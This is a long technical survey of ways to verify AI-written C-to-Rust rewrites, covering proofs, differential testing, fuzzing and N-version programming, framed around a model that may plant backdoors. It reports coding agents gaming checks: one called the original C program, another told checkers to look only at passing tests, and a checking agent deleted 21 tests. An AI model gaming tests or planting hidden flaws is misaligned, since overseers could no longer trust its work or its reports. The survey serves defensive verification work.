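One way to get trustworthy translations is to prove in advance that the translator never makes a mistake. CompCert, a C compiler, has such a proof. Its theorem covers all source programs. If the compiler produces code without reporting an error, the code's observable behaviour is one that the source program allows. Researchers proved this separately for 13 stages of the compiler, using the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), which helps people write formal proofs and checks every step.

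The effort seems to have paid off. CompCert quotes a 2011 study by Yang and colleagues, who found more than 325 new bugs in C compilers by feeding them random programs. They used about six years of processor time testing CompCert's development version and could not make it generate wrong code. However, the proof covers only about 90% of the compiler's algorithms and leaves out, among other things, the final assembling and linking of the program.

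Nobody can do the same for an AI model. A language model has no step-by-step translation algorithm to reason about, as Kim and colleagues point out, and a proof about one model would not carry over to the next. Compilers have the second problem too. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman observed in *Translation Validation* (1998) that every change to a compiler, however small, means redoing its proof, which discourages anyone from improving it.

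Pnueli and colleagues proposed checking each translation after it is made, instead of proving the translator correct. An analyser takes the source program and its translation and either finds a proof that the translation refines the source or produces a counterexample. A second program then checks the proof, and they kept this checker so simple that a person could nearly verify it by reading it. Their example was a compiler from SIGNAL, a language for systems that react continuously to their surroundings, to C.

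Translation validation can give as strong a guarantee as proving the translator correct. Leroy shows that this holds if a validator, itself proved correct, checks every output and blocks any it cannot confirm. CompCert's developers have used this approach for some optimisations.

The method works for AI rewrites because it does not depend on where the translation came from, but the proof is harder to find. A traditional compiler changes a program in predictable ways that the analyser can exploit. Pnueli and colleagues, for example, relied on a particular point in the generated C code where its variables always matched those of the source. A model asked for natural-looking Rust may reorganise the whole program, so a proof that works for one translation may not help with the next.

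### Why nobody has to trust the author of a proof

If proofs are hard to find, it is reasonable to have the model write them too, even though it may be misaligned, as long as something else checks them. A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The checker tests every step, regardless of who wrote the proof or why. If the rewrite contains a backdoor that breaks refinement, the claim of refinement is false, and a sound checker will not accept any proof of it.

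Necula, *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) works out this division of labour for programs from untrusted sources. The recipient first publishes a safety policy, a precise statement of what a program may do. The producer then sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient independently uses the program and the policy to work out what the proof has to establish, so the producer cannot swap in an easier claim. The recipient has to trust only the policy and a small checker. If someone tampers with the program or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

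Necula's guarantee covers only what the policy requires. In one of his examples, the policy requires a hand-written routine that adds up a list of numbers to handle memory and data types properly. A routine that returned the wrong total could still satisfy that policy. Leroy notes that proof-carrying code does not try to show that a program matches an original, so a proof of memory safety would not have caught the wrong comparison in Intel's translation of libgit2. A rewrite needs a proof of refinement instead. Kim and colleagues use proof-carrying code this way, with AI agents writing the refinement proofs and Rocq checking them.

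The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows what people still have to check when software verifies a proof. An AI system produced the argument, and the proof assistant Lean checked a formal version. Szeider did not judge the proof, but read the formal statement that Lean had checked and found that it expressed the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound than the one in the paper. A refinement proof needs a similar review. Its steps can run to many thousands of lines that nobody reads, but somebody must confirm that the theorem is about the right two programs and uses a suitable definition of behaviour. The checker and the definitions of the two languages must also be right.

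A checked refinement proof covers every trace, so unlike a good test result, it is as strong evidence against planted flaws as against accidental ones. It cannot rule out flaws that appear only in behavior the traces leave out.

### Timing and other side channels

CompCert's definition of observable behaviour includes everything a user can see "with the notable exception of execution time and memory consumption". But attackers can measure execution time and use it as a side channel, which is a way of learning a secret from indirect signs instead of from the program's output.

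Password checking is the standard example of a timing leak. A simple routine compares two passwords character by character and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer when more of the opening characters are right. An attacker who can measure the difference can work out the password one character at a time. For eight lower-case letters, that takes at most 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion. *DALC-CT* (2026), a paper on testing for such leaks, describes a careful routine that always compares every character. Programmers call such code constant-time. Both routines accept the right password and reject all others, so they have the same traces, and a rewrite that replaced the careful routine with the simple one would pass a perfect equivalence check.

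Ordinary compilers make changes with this effect without anyone intending harm. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) compiled eight widely used cryptographic libraries for six types of processor, using many versions of the compilers GCC and LLVM. They ran each program with different secret keys and compared the instructions it executed and the memory addresses it used, neither of which should depend on the key in constant-time code.

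Of the 5,716 programs that compiled, 429 (7.5%) took a path that depended on the key, and 368 (6.4%) used memory addresses that depended on it. Compilers had introduced such leaks into five of the eight libraries. One of the five was HACL*, whose source code had been formally verified to have no leaks of this kind.

A function in HACL* chooses between two values according to a secret condition. Its source code does this with arithmetic that takes the same steps either way. Because the arithmetic is equivalent to a choice, some versions of LLVM replaced it on certain processors with a branch that depends on the secret. The function still returns the right value, so the compiler made no error by the standard of refinement, and CompCert's theorem would not forbid the change either.

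Schneider and colleagues did not establish how many of these leaks an attacker could exploit, and some may be harmless. They found fewer on the most common types of processor. Their method can also miss leaks, since it compares only a limited number of runs. But the result for HACL* shows that a property proved about source code may no longer hold when the program runs, even if every compilation step preserves the program's functional behaviour.

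A project has to state protection against timing leaks as a separate requirement. No single trace can reveal a leak, because a program leaks when two runs that differ only in their secrets look different to an attacker. *FreeSBee* (2026) describes an addition to CompCert that tracks where secret data flows and removes the timing differences it would cause. *VellSSLH* (2026) addresses leaks that arise because modern processors predict which path a program will take and run ahead. A wrong prediction can briefly skip a safety check and expose secret data. In VellSSLH, programmers mark which inputs are secret, and the compiler determines where to add protection, supported by about 337,000 lines of Rocq code and proofs. Neither project deals with rewriting specifically, but a rewrite of cryptographic code needs this kind of check as well as a refinement proof.

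Resource use is a simpler omission. If a rewritten parser gives the same answer as the original but takes an hour on a file that the original handled in a millisecond, the traces still match. Anyone who can send such files can take the service down. A project can guard against this by setting time and memory limits and testing them separately.

### Flaws that the original already had

Leroy shows that if the original program meets a specification in every run, so does any program that refines it. A proof of refinement gives no such assurance when the original does not meet the specification. If an old login program accepts an empty password, that behavior is one of its traces, so a faithful rewrite will accept one too. The rewrite will also keep any backdoor that someone planted in the original.

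The definition also covers some repairs but not others. Most memory errors in C are undefined behaviour, so a Rust version that stops with an error instead is still a refinement. But the original's response to the empty password is well defined, so a rewrite that fixes this flaw by refusing the password fails the check, and a person has to review the fix along with the other intended differences.

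## Differential testing: running old and new code on the same inputs

Few rewrites come with a proof of refinement. Most projects instead rely on differential testing, running the old and new programs on the same inputs and comparing their behavior. Any difference is a counterexample that anyone can reproduce. Agreement is weaker evidence because it covers only the inputs somebody tried, and a backdoor may respond to a single input that nobody tested.

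### The procedure

The tester first builds both programs, and the build settings can affect the results. By default, Rust code that overflows an integer stops with an error in a debug build but continues with a wrapped-around number in a release build. A project should therefore test the build it intends to ship.

The inputs can come from an existing test suite, recordings of real use, or a fuzzer, a program that automatically generates very large numbers of inputs. Sim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *ENCRUST*, needed inputs for eight C libraries that had no tests. For each library, they wrote a small driver that feeds it bytes from a fuzzer, and they ran each candidate input twice on the original C program. They discarded any input that crashed the program or gave different output the second time, since it would have no stable answer to compare against, and kept 1,000 per library. Like Lincoln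 Laboratory's scoring, though, this filter also removes inputs on which the C code plainly misbehaves.

The two programs may also take their data in different forms. A C function might take a memory address and a length where the Rust version takes a single list. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch et al., 2025) studies a translation system that handles this automatically. The system examines the C function's parameters, result and global variables, then generates a harness, a small program that turns the fuzzer's raw bytes into suitable values, calls both functions and compares the results. Harness problems can be visible, as in one file where the model sometimes turned a C macro into a Rust function and the fuzzer could not find a matching function in the C code. But a harness that dropped part of the result would hide every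 difference in that part, so the model under suspicion should not write the harness.

Text outputs can be compared exactly. Calculations with fractions need some tolerance because computers round, so two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order may disagree in the last digit. A larger tolerance causes fewer false alarms but hides more real differences.

Someone then has to judge whether a difference matters. Weiss and colleagues' fuzzer stops at both crashes and differing results, but their system ignores a crash unless it happens only in the Rust version. Some differences are repairs that the rewrite was meant to make, and a tool that only counted differences would score them as errors. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) put 20 old security flaws back into mujs, a JavaScript interpreter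 written in C. They translated it with Reboot, their system of cooperating AI agents, and ran the known attack inputs on both versions. The translation removed 14 of the flaws. Four more no longer corrupted memory but still led to some other kind of failure, and two that let an attacker exhaust the program's stack memory survived.

If the fuzzer in Weiss and colleagues' system finds a difference, the system shows it to the model and prompts it for a correction. If the fuzzer finds no difference before time runs out, the translation counts as a success. They tested the system on 50 C files averaging 40 lines each, and 30 of the files were unpublished automotive code. With GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, and a single attempt per run, at least one of five runs succeeded for 69% of the files. One round of feedback raised this to 78%, and three more rounds only to 79%. The system usually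 failed on the longer files. Weiss and colleagues consider a clean fuzzing run strong evidence of equivalence for functions this small, but not proof.

### When the writer can see the tests

Feedback improves translations, but it also changes what a good test result means. The clearest case is Reboot, which Wang and colleagues used with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate six interpreters (programs that run code written in another language). The agents were given a test suite for each program and revised the translation until it passed every test. This took 28 to 90 hours and cost about $460 to $1,780 per program, plus a few short interventions by a person.

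One researcher spent 10 to 20 hours per program on held-out tests, which the agents never saw. The researcher wrote about ten by hand, expanded the set with a coding agent, and took the expected results from the original C program. The team ran these tests only after the translation was complete.

| Program | Language it runs | Lines of C | Supplied tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
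| wren | Wren | 8,325 | 851 of 851 | 134 of 146 (92%) |
| awk | Awk | 6,332 | 279 of 279 | 160 of 203 (79%) |
| gnu-bc | A calculator language | 7,525 | 134 of 134 | 99 of 126 (79%) |
| mujs | JavaScript | 17,090 | 187 of 187 | 163 of 218 (75%) |
| picoc | A subset of C | 8,486 | 154 of 154 | 139 of 200 (70%) |
| pocketpy | A subset of Python | 23,271 | 83 of 83 | 125 of 203 (62%) |

More than a fifth of the held-out tests failed in five of the six translations, even though the supplied test suites ran between 74% and 88% of the lines in each C program.

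A second experiment shows that two translations with perfect scores on the supplied tests can differ widely on other tests. Reboot normally starts from a stripped-down interpreter and adds features one at a time, but Wang and colleagues also had the agents translate mujs in one go. Both translations passed all 187 supplied tests. The researchers then ran both on the official JavaScript conformance tests, keeping only the 9,853 that the original C program passes. After small fixes to the test setup, the step-by-step translation passed 84% of them and the other passed 36%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact gap could be partly luck, but it is very large. The agents worked until they passed every supplied test, so their perfect scores reflect when they stopped more than how well the translations work.

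Agents can also reach a passing score without doing the work. When Wang and colleagues tried to translate pocketpy in one go, the translating agent at first produced a program that called the original C program. Differential testing would have found perfect agreement because it would have compared the C code with itself. Reboot's checks caught this. In a second attempt, the agent managing the others told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed. In a different translation, a checking agent deleted 21 tests. Nothing suggests that any of this was sabotage, but anyone who distrusts the model has to keep the tests, and the software that runs them, out of the model's reach.

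The same caution applies to *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (Dehghan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tested a system called Rustine on 23 C programs of up to 13,200 lines. The translations passed 1,063,099 of 1,221,192 assertions, or 87%, at an average cost of 48 cents per program. An assertion is a single check inside a test, such as "this result equals 6". Dehghan and colleagues count assertions because some test suites in earlier research contain tests with none, and passing such a test shows only that the program ran. The suites used for Rustine executed 72% of lines on average. Rustine also has the model translate the test code into Rust, which is convenient if the model is honest but would give a dishonest model control over the tests used to check its translation.

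Encrust, Sim and colleagues' system, passed every test on 15 programs totalling 197,706 lines of C. This was almost guaranteed, because Encrust undoes any change that breaks a test. The tests ran fewer than half of the functions, reaching 314 of 1,210 in seven standard Unix utilities and 631 of 1,156 in eight libraries. Sim and colleagues acknowledge that nothing checks the behaviour of the rest. They had to add a separate search for function calls that compile but are made incorrectly, because the tests would reveal such an error only if they ran that call.

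Held-out tests can therefore catch unintentional errors that visible tests miss, because they sample the program's behaviour on cases the model did not work on. A 25% failure rate on them is reason to expect that many mistakes remain. Once somebody feeds the failures back to the model, the held-out tests become visible tests and lose this advantage.

Planted flaws are harder to catch than accidental ones. A model that can run the tests while writing the code can check that they don't expose its flaw, so a perfect score on visible tests is almost no evidence against sabotage. Held-out tests prevent this check and help if the flaw affects a fair range of inputs, but they would probably miss a flaw triggered by one input in billions.

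### How far random inputs reach

A program whose only input is one 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A machine running a billion random tests a second completes about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ tests in a year, which covers only about 0.17% of the inputs even if it never repeats one. Testing them all would take about 585 years. If the rewrite misbehaves on exactly one input, a year of testing has roughly a 1 in 600 chance of finding it.

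Random testing is much better at estimating how often a program fails. As with AISI's 297 sabotage scenarios, a clean run rules out high failure rates. If *n* random tests all pass, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, so a million clean tests suggest a rate below about three in a million. But random testing is too slow for the most demanding uses. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs.

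The failure rate is a poor measure of how dangerous a backdoor is. If a rewritten program goes wrong on one random input in a trillion, ordinary users will hardly ever notice, but an attacker who knows that input can trigger the failure every time.

Random testing does find errors that show up on many different inputs, even in mature software. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) is the source of the 325 compiler bugs that CompCert's developers cite. It describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the compiled programs disagree, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years, every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Differential testing found these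 many bugs even though the compilers had already been tested and programmers used them every day.

### Guiding the search

Most modern fuzzers choose new inputs based on how the program handled earlier ones. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the popular fuzzer AFL++ adds code to the program to record which branches each input takes. When an input reaches a new part of the program, AFL++ saves it, makes small random changes to it and runs the program on the results. It can therefore reach a rarely used part of the program in stages.

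The gain can be enormous when a program does something only if eight bytes of its input match a fixed value. A random input has the one in 2⁶⁴ chance of matching given above. Newer versions of AFL++ can split this comparison into eight one-byte comparisons. Each correct byte then opens a new branch, so the fuzzer saves the input and moves on to the next byte. One byte has 256 possible values, so if the fuzzer changes the right byte each time, it needs about 2,000 tries in all, which take less than a second on a fast program.

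The fuzzer depends on a signal of partial progress. Kokkonis and colleagues list among the known obstacles large input spaces, complicated file formats, slow programs and operations that are hard to reverse, such as cryptography. Coverage is also a crude signal. Two inputs can take the same branches and produce different results, but coverage gives the fuzzer no basis for keeping both.

The fuzzer should track which branches each input reaches in both the old and new programs. If it tracks only the old program, it can't tell when an input reaches a branch that exists only in the rewrite, which is where a backdoor could be. Reviewers can also use the coverage record to start with the code that no input has reached.

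Symbolic execution instead treats the input as an unknown, like *x* in algebra. It follows a path through the program and collects the conditions an input must meet to take that path. A solver then looks for a value that meets them all. The solver may take a fraction of a second to satisfy an equality test that random inputs would take centuries to pass. In symbolic differential testing, the solver looks for an input on which the old and new programs give different results. RustAssure and VERT, two systems that check C-to-Rust translations, use methods of this kind. Each branch can double the number of paths and each loop can add many more, so these methods work best on small pieces of code. A solver can also get stuck on the operations that stop a fuzzer.

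### Using a fuzzer to look for backdoors

An ordinary fuzzer detects crashes, which a well-made backdoor doesn't cause. Kokkonis and colleagues built ROSA to detect such backdoors without an original program for comparison. It relies on the assumption that inputs which take similar routes through a program should have similar effects. It compares those effects using the program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as reading a file or starting another program.

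ROSA first fuzzes the program briefly, for one minute in the main experiment, to collect ordinary inputs, and then fuzzes it for much longer. For each new input, it finds the ordinary input that took the most similar path through the code and compares the kinds of system call the two produced. If the kinds differ, it reports the pair to a person. In one case, the report showed ProFTPD, a file server, trying to open a command shell with full administrator rights, which a file server should not do.

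The researchers tested ROSA on 17 backdoors. Seven were real, from router software and from attacks on open-source projects. One was the researchers' own example, a password hidden in the Unix tool sudo. A colleague who had not worked on ROSA planted the other nine, and the developers searched for those without knowing how they worked. Each run lasted eight hours on eight processor cores. ROSA found the backdoor in 156 of 180 runs, after an hour and a half on average. A person had to look at about seven reports per backdoor, and 31 in the worst case, at roughly two minutes each. The only older tool that still worked, Stringer, found four of the 17 and produced 308 items to inspect on average.

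These results are good, and false alarms are rare enough for routine use. But Kokkonis and colleagues concede that an advanced backdoor might escape ROSA's comparison. They also left out the best-known recent backdoor, the 2024 one in the compression tool xz, because triggering it requires a secret key that no fuzzer could guess in reasonable time.

In all 24 failed runs, the fuzzer never produced an input that triggered the backdoor; whenever it did produce one, ROSA recognised it. ROSA missed one router backdoor in all ten runs with the standard starting inputs, but found it in seven of ten once the researchers supplied starting inputs aimed at the part of the program that reads web addresses. A project that has the original program can make a more direct comparison than ROSA does, but even a perfect comparison would not have found the backdoor in any of the failed runs, because none of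 their inputs triggered it.

### Comparing the programs in live use

To use a backdoor, an attacker has to send the input that triggers it. A project can catch that input by running the old and new programs side by side on real traffic. Both programs receive every request, users get the old program's answer, and the system logs any disagreement. As long as the new program cannot affect anything outside the comparison, triggering its backdoor only creates a record. The method is also good at finding honest mistakes, because live traffic contains unusual but legitimate inputs that no tester thought of. But a backdoor that nobody uses during the trial won't appear in the log, and the protection ends when the project switches the old program off.

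Some safety-critical systems keep running two programs side by side after they enter service. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the controls for the wing flaps and slats of the Airbus A310. Two separately written programs ran on different processors, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs stayed too far apart for a set time. The crew could still land safely by other means. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

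Both designs depend on having a safe response to disagreement. A login service has one too, since it can refuse access unless both versions accept the password, so a backdoor in only one version would let nobody in. Many other programs have no equally safe response. Running an old C program permanently also leaves its memory errors exposed to attackers, which undoes much of the benefit of the rewrite.

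### Several versions and shared mistakes

The alternative is to have different writers produce two or more new versions and compare them with each other, which AI makes affordable. This approach, known as N-version programming, assumes that the versions fail independently. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, both should fail on only one in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by having 27 students at two universities write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Some supporters of N-version programming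 criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI forty years later and found the same result. It used 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, of which 48 produced a version that passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages didn't help much.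 Of the 146 pairs of versions in different languages where both versions had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Comparing versions still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues combined three versions by majority vote, the average fell from 387 to 131 failures per million tests. The median was zero with or without voting, so most of the gain came from outvoting a few bad versions. Some groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because voting cannot remove a mistake that the majority shares.

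*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with twelve models and 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five versions raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and the figure dropped below 30% when all the versions came from one model. It is unclear whether better models will help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree with each other more often when both are wrong, but it used benchmark questions and résumés, not code.

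People and models seem to find different things hard. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) reports that pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one improved reliability by factors of about 2 to 15 on three problems. The gain is probably smaller when the pair is a rewrite and its original, because the model works from the human's code and may copy its mistakes.

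All these experiments concern honest errors. Two honest writers may misread the same sentence of a specification, but an honest writer has no reason to reproduce somebody else's backdoor. An independent second version could therefore protect better against a planted flaw than against an honest error, provided that both versions receive the input that triggers the flaw. Tests probably won't include that input, but in live use both versions will receive it as soon as somebody tries the backdoor.

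The second version must be independent of whatever might have sabotaged the first. Two copies of one misaligned model might plant the same flaw, and so might two models trained on the same poisoned data. Running the copies separately may not keep them independent, since AISI's agents found each other's messages on GitHub. Using models from different developers, with no shared place to leave messages, is safer.

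## Machine-checked proofs that old and new code agree

A proof of refinement covers the inputs that testing misses, but until recently people had to write such proofs largely by hand, which could take years for a program of a few thousand lines. In November 2026 Kim and colleagues presented R2C2, a tool in which AI agents write a proof that a Rust translation refines its C original. It works well on small programs, most about a dozen lines long. Production codebases are thousands of times longer and contain much that R2C2 cannot yet handle.

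### How R2C2 builds a proof

Kim and colleagues explain the method with a C function that checks whether a list of integers contains a duplicate. The function copies the list, sorts the copy and looks for equal neighbours. The Rust translation does the same, but stores the copy differently and finds equal neighbours with library functions.

The user supplies both programs, names the function to compare and states which inputs it should accept. An AI agent then matches up the arguments. The C function takes the address of the first number and a separate count, while the Rust function takes one argument that holds both. The agent records that the two C arguments together represent a list, as does the single Rust argument.

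Researchers have defined C and Rust mathematically, but not in the same terms, so nobody can directly state that a Rust program refines a C one. R2C2 avoids this problem by compiling both programs to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that the compilers Clang (for C) and rustc (for Rust) both produce before machine code. It switches off optimisations that would add needless differences between the two results, such as loop unrolling, which repeats the body of a loop to save time.

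The two programs still arrange their data differently after compilation. The C copy is a plain row of numbers in memory. Rust stores the numbers in one place and, in another, a small record of their address, their count and the space reserved for them. A byte-by-byte comparison of memory would fail even for a correct translation, so R2C2 relates both layouts to a shared abstract value. If the C row and the Rust record both represent the list 3, 1, 3, they match. R2C2 has these shared values for lists, text, records, two-dimensional tables and files. It also describes library functions by what they do to these values, so the C and Rust sorting functions are both described as turning a list into its sorted version.

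Most of the proof is the same for every translation, and the developers completed that part in advance. A second agent has to prove the one remaining statement, roughly that both functions produce the same abstract results when given the same abstract input. The agent follows the two programs side by side. Both copy the same list and sort it, so they hold the same sorted list. For the loop, the agent has to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass. Here the invariant is that both programs are about to compare the same two neighbours. On each pass, either both programs stop with the same answer or both move on to the next pair, with the invariant still true. This argument covers lists of every length the machine can hold.

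If the Rust loop had a hidden branch that gave the wrong answer for one particular list, the proof would fail at that branch and the agent could not complete it.

Rocq, the proof assistant used to verify CompCert, checks every step of the proof. R2C2 also confirms that the agent has not added assumptions or left gaps, and prevents it from weakening the final theorem. If the agent concludes that the statement is false, it proposes a counterexample. R2C2 runs both programs on that input, checking for undefined behaviour on the C side, and makes the agent continue if the input does not reveal a real difference. A dishonest agent could withhold a counterexample, but the translation would remain unproved.

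The first agent's work needs more care because its matching of arguments becomes part of the theorem, and Rocq cannot check whether that matching is correct. Developers who distrust the model should have a person review the matching.

### Which translations passed

Kim and colleagues tested R2C2 on 519 C programs from the benchmark for VERT, an earlier tool. Most implement standard algorithms on numbers, text and tables, and 15 are parts of real projects. The 519 programs average 13.3 lines, and the longest has 154. One OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, translated them into Rust, and another, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote the proofs.

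R2C2 proved 486 of the 519 translations correct and produced counterexamples for 26. It failed on the other seven because they used features it does not support, most often records that refer to other records of the same kind, as linked lists and trees usually do.

The researchers examined the 26 counterexamples by hand and found that only three were genuine. One comes from a C program that turns a string of digits into a list of numbers. The program stores the string's 64-bit length in a 32-bit variable *n*, so the upper half is lost. It then makes a list with *n* + 1 places and copies *n* digits into it. The Rust version truncates the length in the same way when it makes its list, but then loops over the whole string.

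| Length of the string | Value of *n* | C program | Rust program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Copies all 3 digits | Copies all 3 digits |
| 2³² + 3 = 4,294,967,299 | 3 | Copies the first 3 digits | Stops with an error at the fourth digit |

The two programs disagree only on strings of 2³² characters or more. Up to about 2.1 billion characters, *n* holds the true length. For longer strings below 2³² characters, the C program tries to create a list whose size overflows or is not positive. That is undefined behaviour, so refinement allows the Rust version to do anything.

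This error only makes the Rust program stop, so nobody would mistake it for a backdoor. But triggering it requires a string of more than four gigabytes, which few test suites contain. A backdoor's trigger is likely to be an equally unusual input.

The other two genuine counterexamples arise when the computer runs out of memory. The C program is notified that its memory request failed and can carry on, whereas the Rust program stops. Kim and colleagues accept that many users would count these translations as correct, and suggest that R2C2 could assume that memory never runs out.

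The 23 false counterexamples come from undefined behaviour, mostly signed overflow. R2C2 compares compiled programs, and by then the C compiler has replaced the undefined behaviour with one definite result. A Rust program that safely stops with an error therefore does not match. A person has to sort out such cases.

Each proof or counterexample took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average, not counting the seven failures. Half cost $1.09 or less. The most expensive, for a program with three nested loops, took more than five and a half hours and cost $44. The average is about 22 cents per line of C, roughly ten times the two cents a line that Intel's team paid to have libgit2 translated.

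### A small image library

As a harder test, Kim and colleagues used the 312-line C reference code for QOI, an image compression format. Of its four functions, one reads a compressed file and calls another to unpack it, and the remaining two do the reverse. R2C2 proved that the translated reading and writing functions agree with the C code. The proofs took 12.6 hours for the reading function and 7.0 hours for the writing function.

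That is almost four minutes of the agent's time per line, compared with less than two in the main benchmark. The time needed seems to grow faster than the length of the program, but one larger program is weak evidence for a trend.

These functions open, read and close files, and those operations are part of a program's visible behaviour. R2C2 gives each kind of file operation the same name in both languages and requires the two programs to perform matching operations in the same order. A rewrite that read a whole file at once, where the original read it in pieces, would fail this check even if users could not tell the difference. The researchers do not claim to support input and output fully. Their model covers only a few file functions and leaves out C's buffering, which holds data back and writes it in batches.

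### Checks with bounds or conditions

VERT, published in 2025, compiles the C program to a portable instruction format called WebAssembly, then translates the result into Rust by fixed rules. This produces a reference version in the same language as the AI's translation. VERT runs both versions on random inputs and then applies bounded model checking, in which a solver considers many inputs at once but follows each loop for only a set number of passes.

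*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) uses symbolic execution to derive a formula for each of a function's outputs in C and in Rust. It represents the two formulas as graphs and counts the edits needed to turn one into the other. Zero edits means that the outputs match. Bai and Palit chose this method over a solver to keep the tool simple, but it can count equal formulas as different if they are written differently, such as *x* + *x* and 2*x*. RustAssure treats the result of a call to another function as an unknown, so it can check one function even when others do not compile.

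Bai and Palit tried RustAssure on five C codebases of 287 to 3,039 lines. GPT-4o produced Rust that compiled for 89.8% of the functions, and 72% of the outputs matched. RustAssure also found errors that the projects' own tests had missed. In a text-handling library, for example, one translated function returned the wrong byte when the text was invalid, and the library's tests never checked that byte.

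On the 519 translations used to test R2C2, VERT passed 158 and RustAssure passed 147. VERT also reported counterexamples for 120 translations that R2C2 had proved correct, but none was genuine. In 65 cases, it had given the function impossible inputs, such as a list and a length that didn't match it. The comparison somewhat favors R2C2, because its developers had chosen suitable input limits for every program by hand and VERT had only two minutes for each of its two checks.

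More time would probably not have helped with the long string. VERT followed loops for up to 14 passes and RustAssure used lists of 100 elements, while the error appears only with more than four billion characters. VERT reported a counterexample for that program, but the input was invalid. RustAssure reported a difference without giving an input that would show it. Neither tool reached a result on the two translations that differ when memory runs out.

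*HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of long loops by translating eBPF programs, which cannot have them. Linux loads these programs into its kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network traffic or record what the machine is doing. The kernel accepts an eBPF program only after establishing that it will finish within a limited number of steps, so symbolic execution can often follow every path to its end.

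Heimdall has a model translate the C program into Rust and compiles both to eBPF instructions. It then derives formulas for what each program returns, stores and reports, and a solver looks for an input on which the formulas give different results. The translation passes if the solver proves that no such input exists. Of 115 real programs, 109 passed, at an average of 17.7 minutes and $3.04 each, including translation. Heimdall verified only some of the entry points for three others, and the last three exceeded its limits entirely. Half of the 115 came from one collection of monitoring tools that average 175 lines, much longer than most of R2C2's programs.

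The guarantee covers only runs in which every call to the kernel's helper functions succeeds, and it assumes that memory the program never wrote to contains zeros. Dasu and colleagues added these conditions so that a Rust program that handles a failed call properly, or clears its memory first, would not count as different from C code that doesn't. But helper calls do fail in production, and Heimdall's proof does not cover what the program does when they fail.

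If the solver finds a difference, a model judges whether the translation is wrong or the original has a bug. If it reports a bug, the process stops and a developer reviews the verdict, so an untrusted model cannot get its own wrong translation accepted by reporting a bug in the original. Heimdall found nine bugs in the original programs this way, and maintainers have fixed eight. One bug made a program copy about four kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory along with every file name it reported.

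| Tool | Method | What a pass covers | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | AI-written proof, checked by Rocq | Every permitted input, and runs of any length | 486 of 519 |
| VERT | Random tests, then bounded model checking | The inputs tried, and loops of up to 14 passes | 158 of 519 |
| RustAssure | Formulas compared as graphs | Paths explored within 3 hours, with lists of 100 elements | 147 of 519 |
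| Heimdall | Symbolic execution and a solver | Every input, if helper calls succeed and unwritten memory is zero | 109 of 115 |

In one of Heimdall's experiments, coding agents were usually wrong when they believed that their translations were equivalent to the original programs. Dasu and colleagues gave 51 of the programs to four models working as ordinary coding agents, which continued until they believed that they had succeeded. Every translation compiled, and the kernel accepted 71% to 96% of them, depending on the model, but only 12% to 22% were equivalent. Some of the rest differed only in where they stored a value, but others stored the wrong value. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, raised its share of equivalent translations from 22% to 98% when it could use Heimdall's checks while it worked.

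A model can use feedback from failed proofs to revise its translation without weakening the evidence, which is not true of feedback from tests. A translation proved on the twentieth attempt has met the same conditions, on the same complete set of inputs, as one proved on the first.

### Earlier proofs about compiled code

R2C2 and Heimdall build on earlier work on checking what compilers do. Alive2, from 2021, checks individual optimisations in the LLVM compiler framework. It uses a solver to check whether the code after an optimisation refines the code before it. Like VERT, it considers only runs up to a bound. In Crellvm, an earlier tool, the optimiser produces a proof along with its output, and a verified checker then examines the proof. Kim and colleagues point out that both tools compare two programs in the same language.

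The best-known precedent for a whole system is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and proving that they meet their specification took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein extended the result to machine code by using translation validation to show that the compiled kernel refines the C source.

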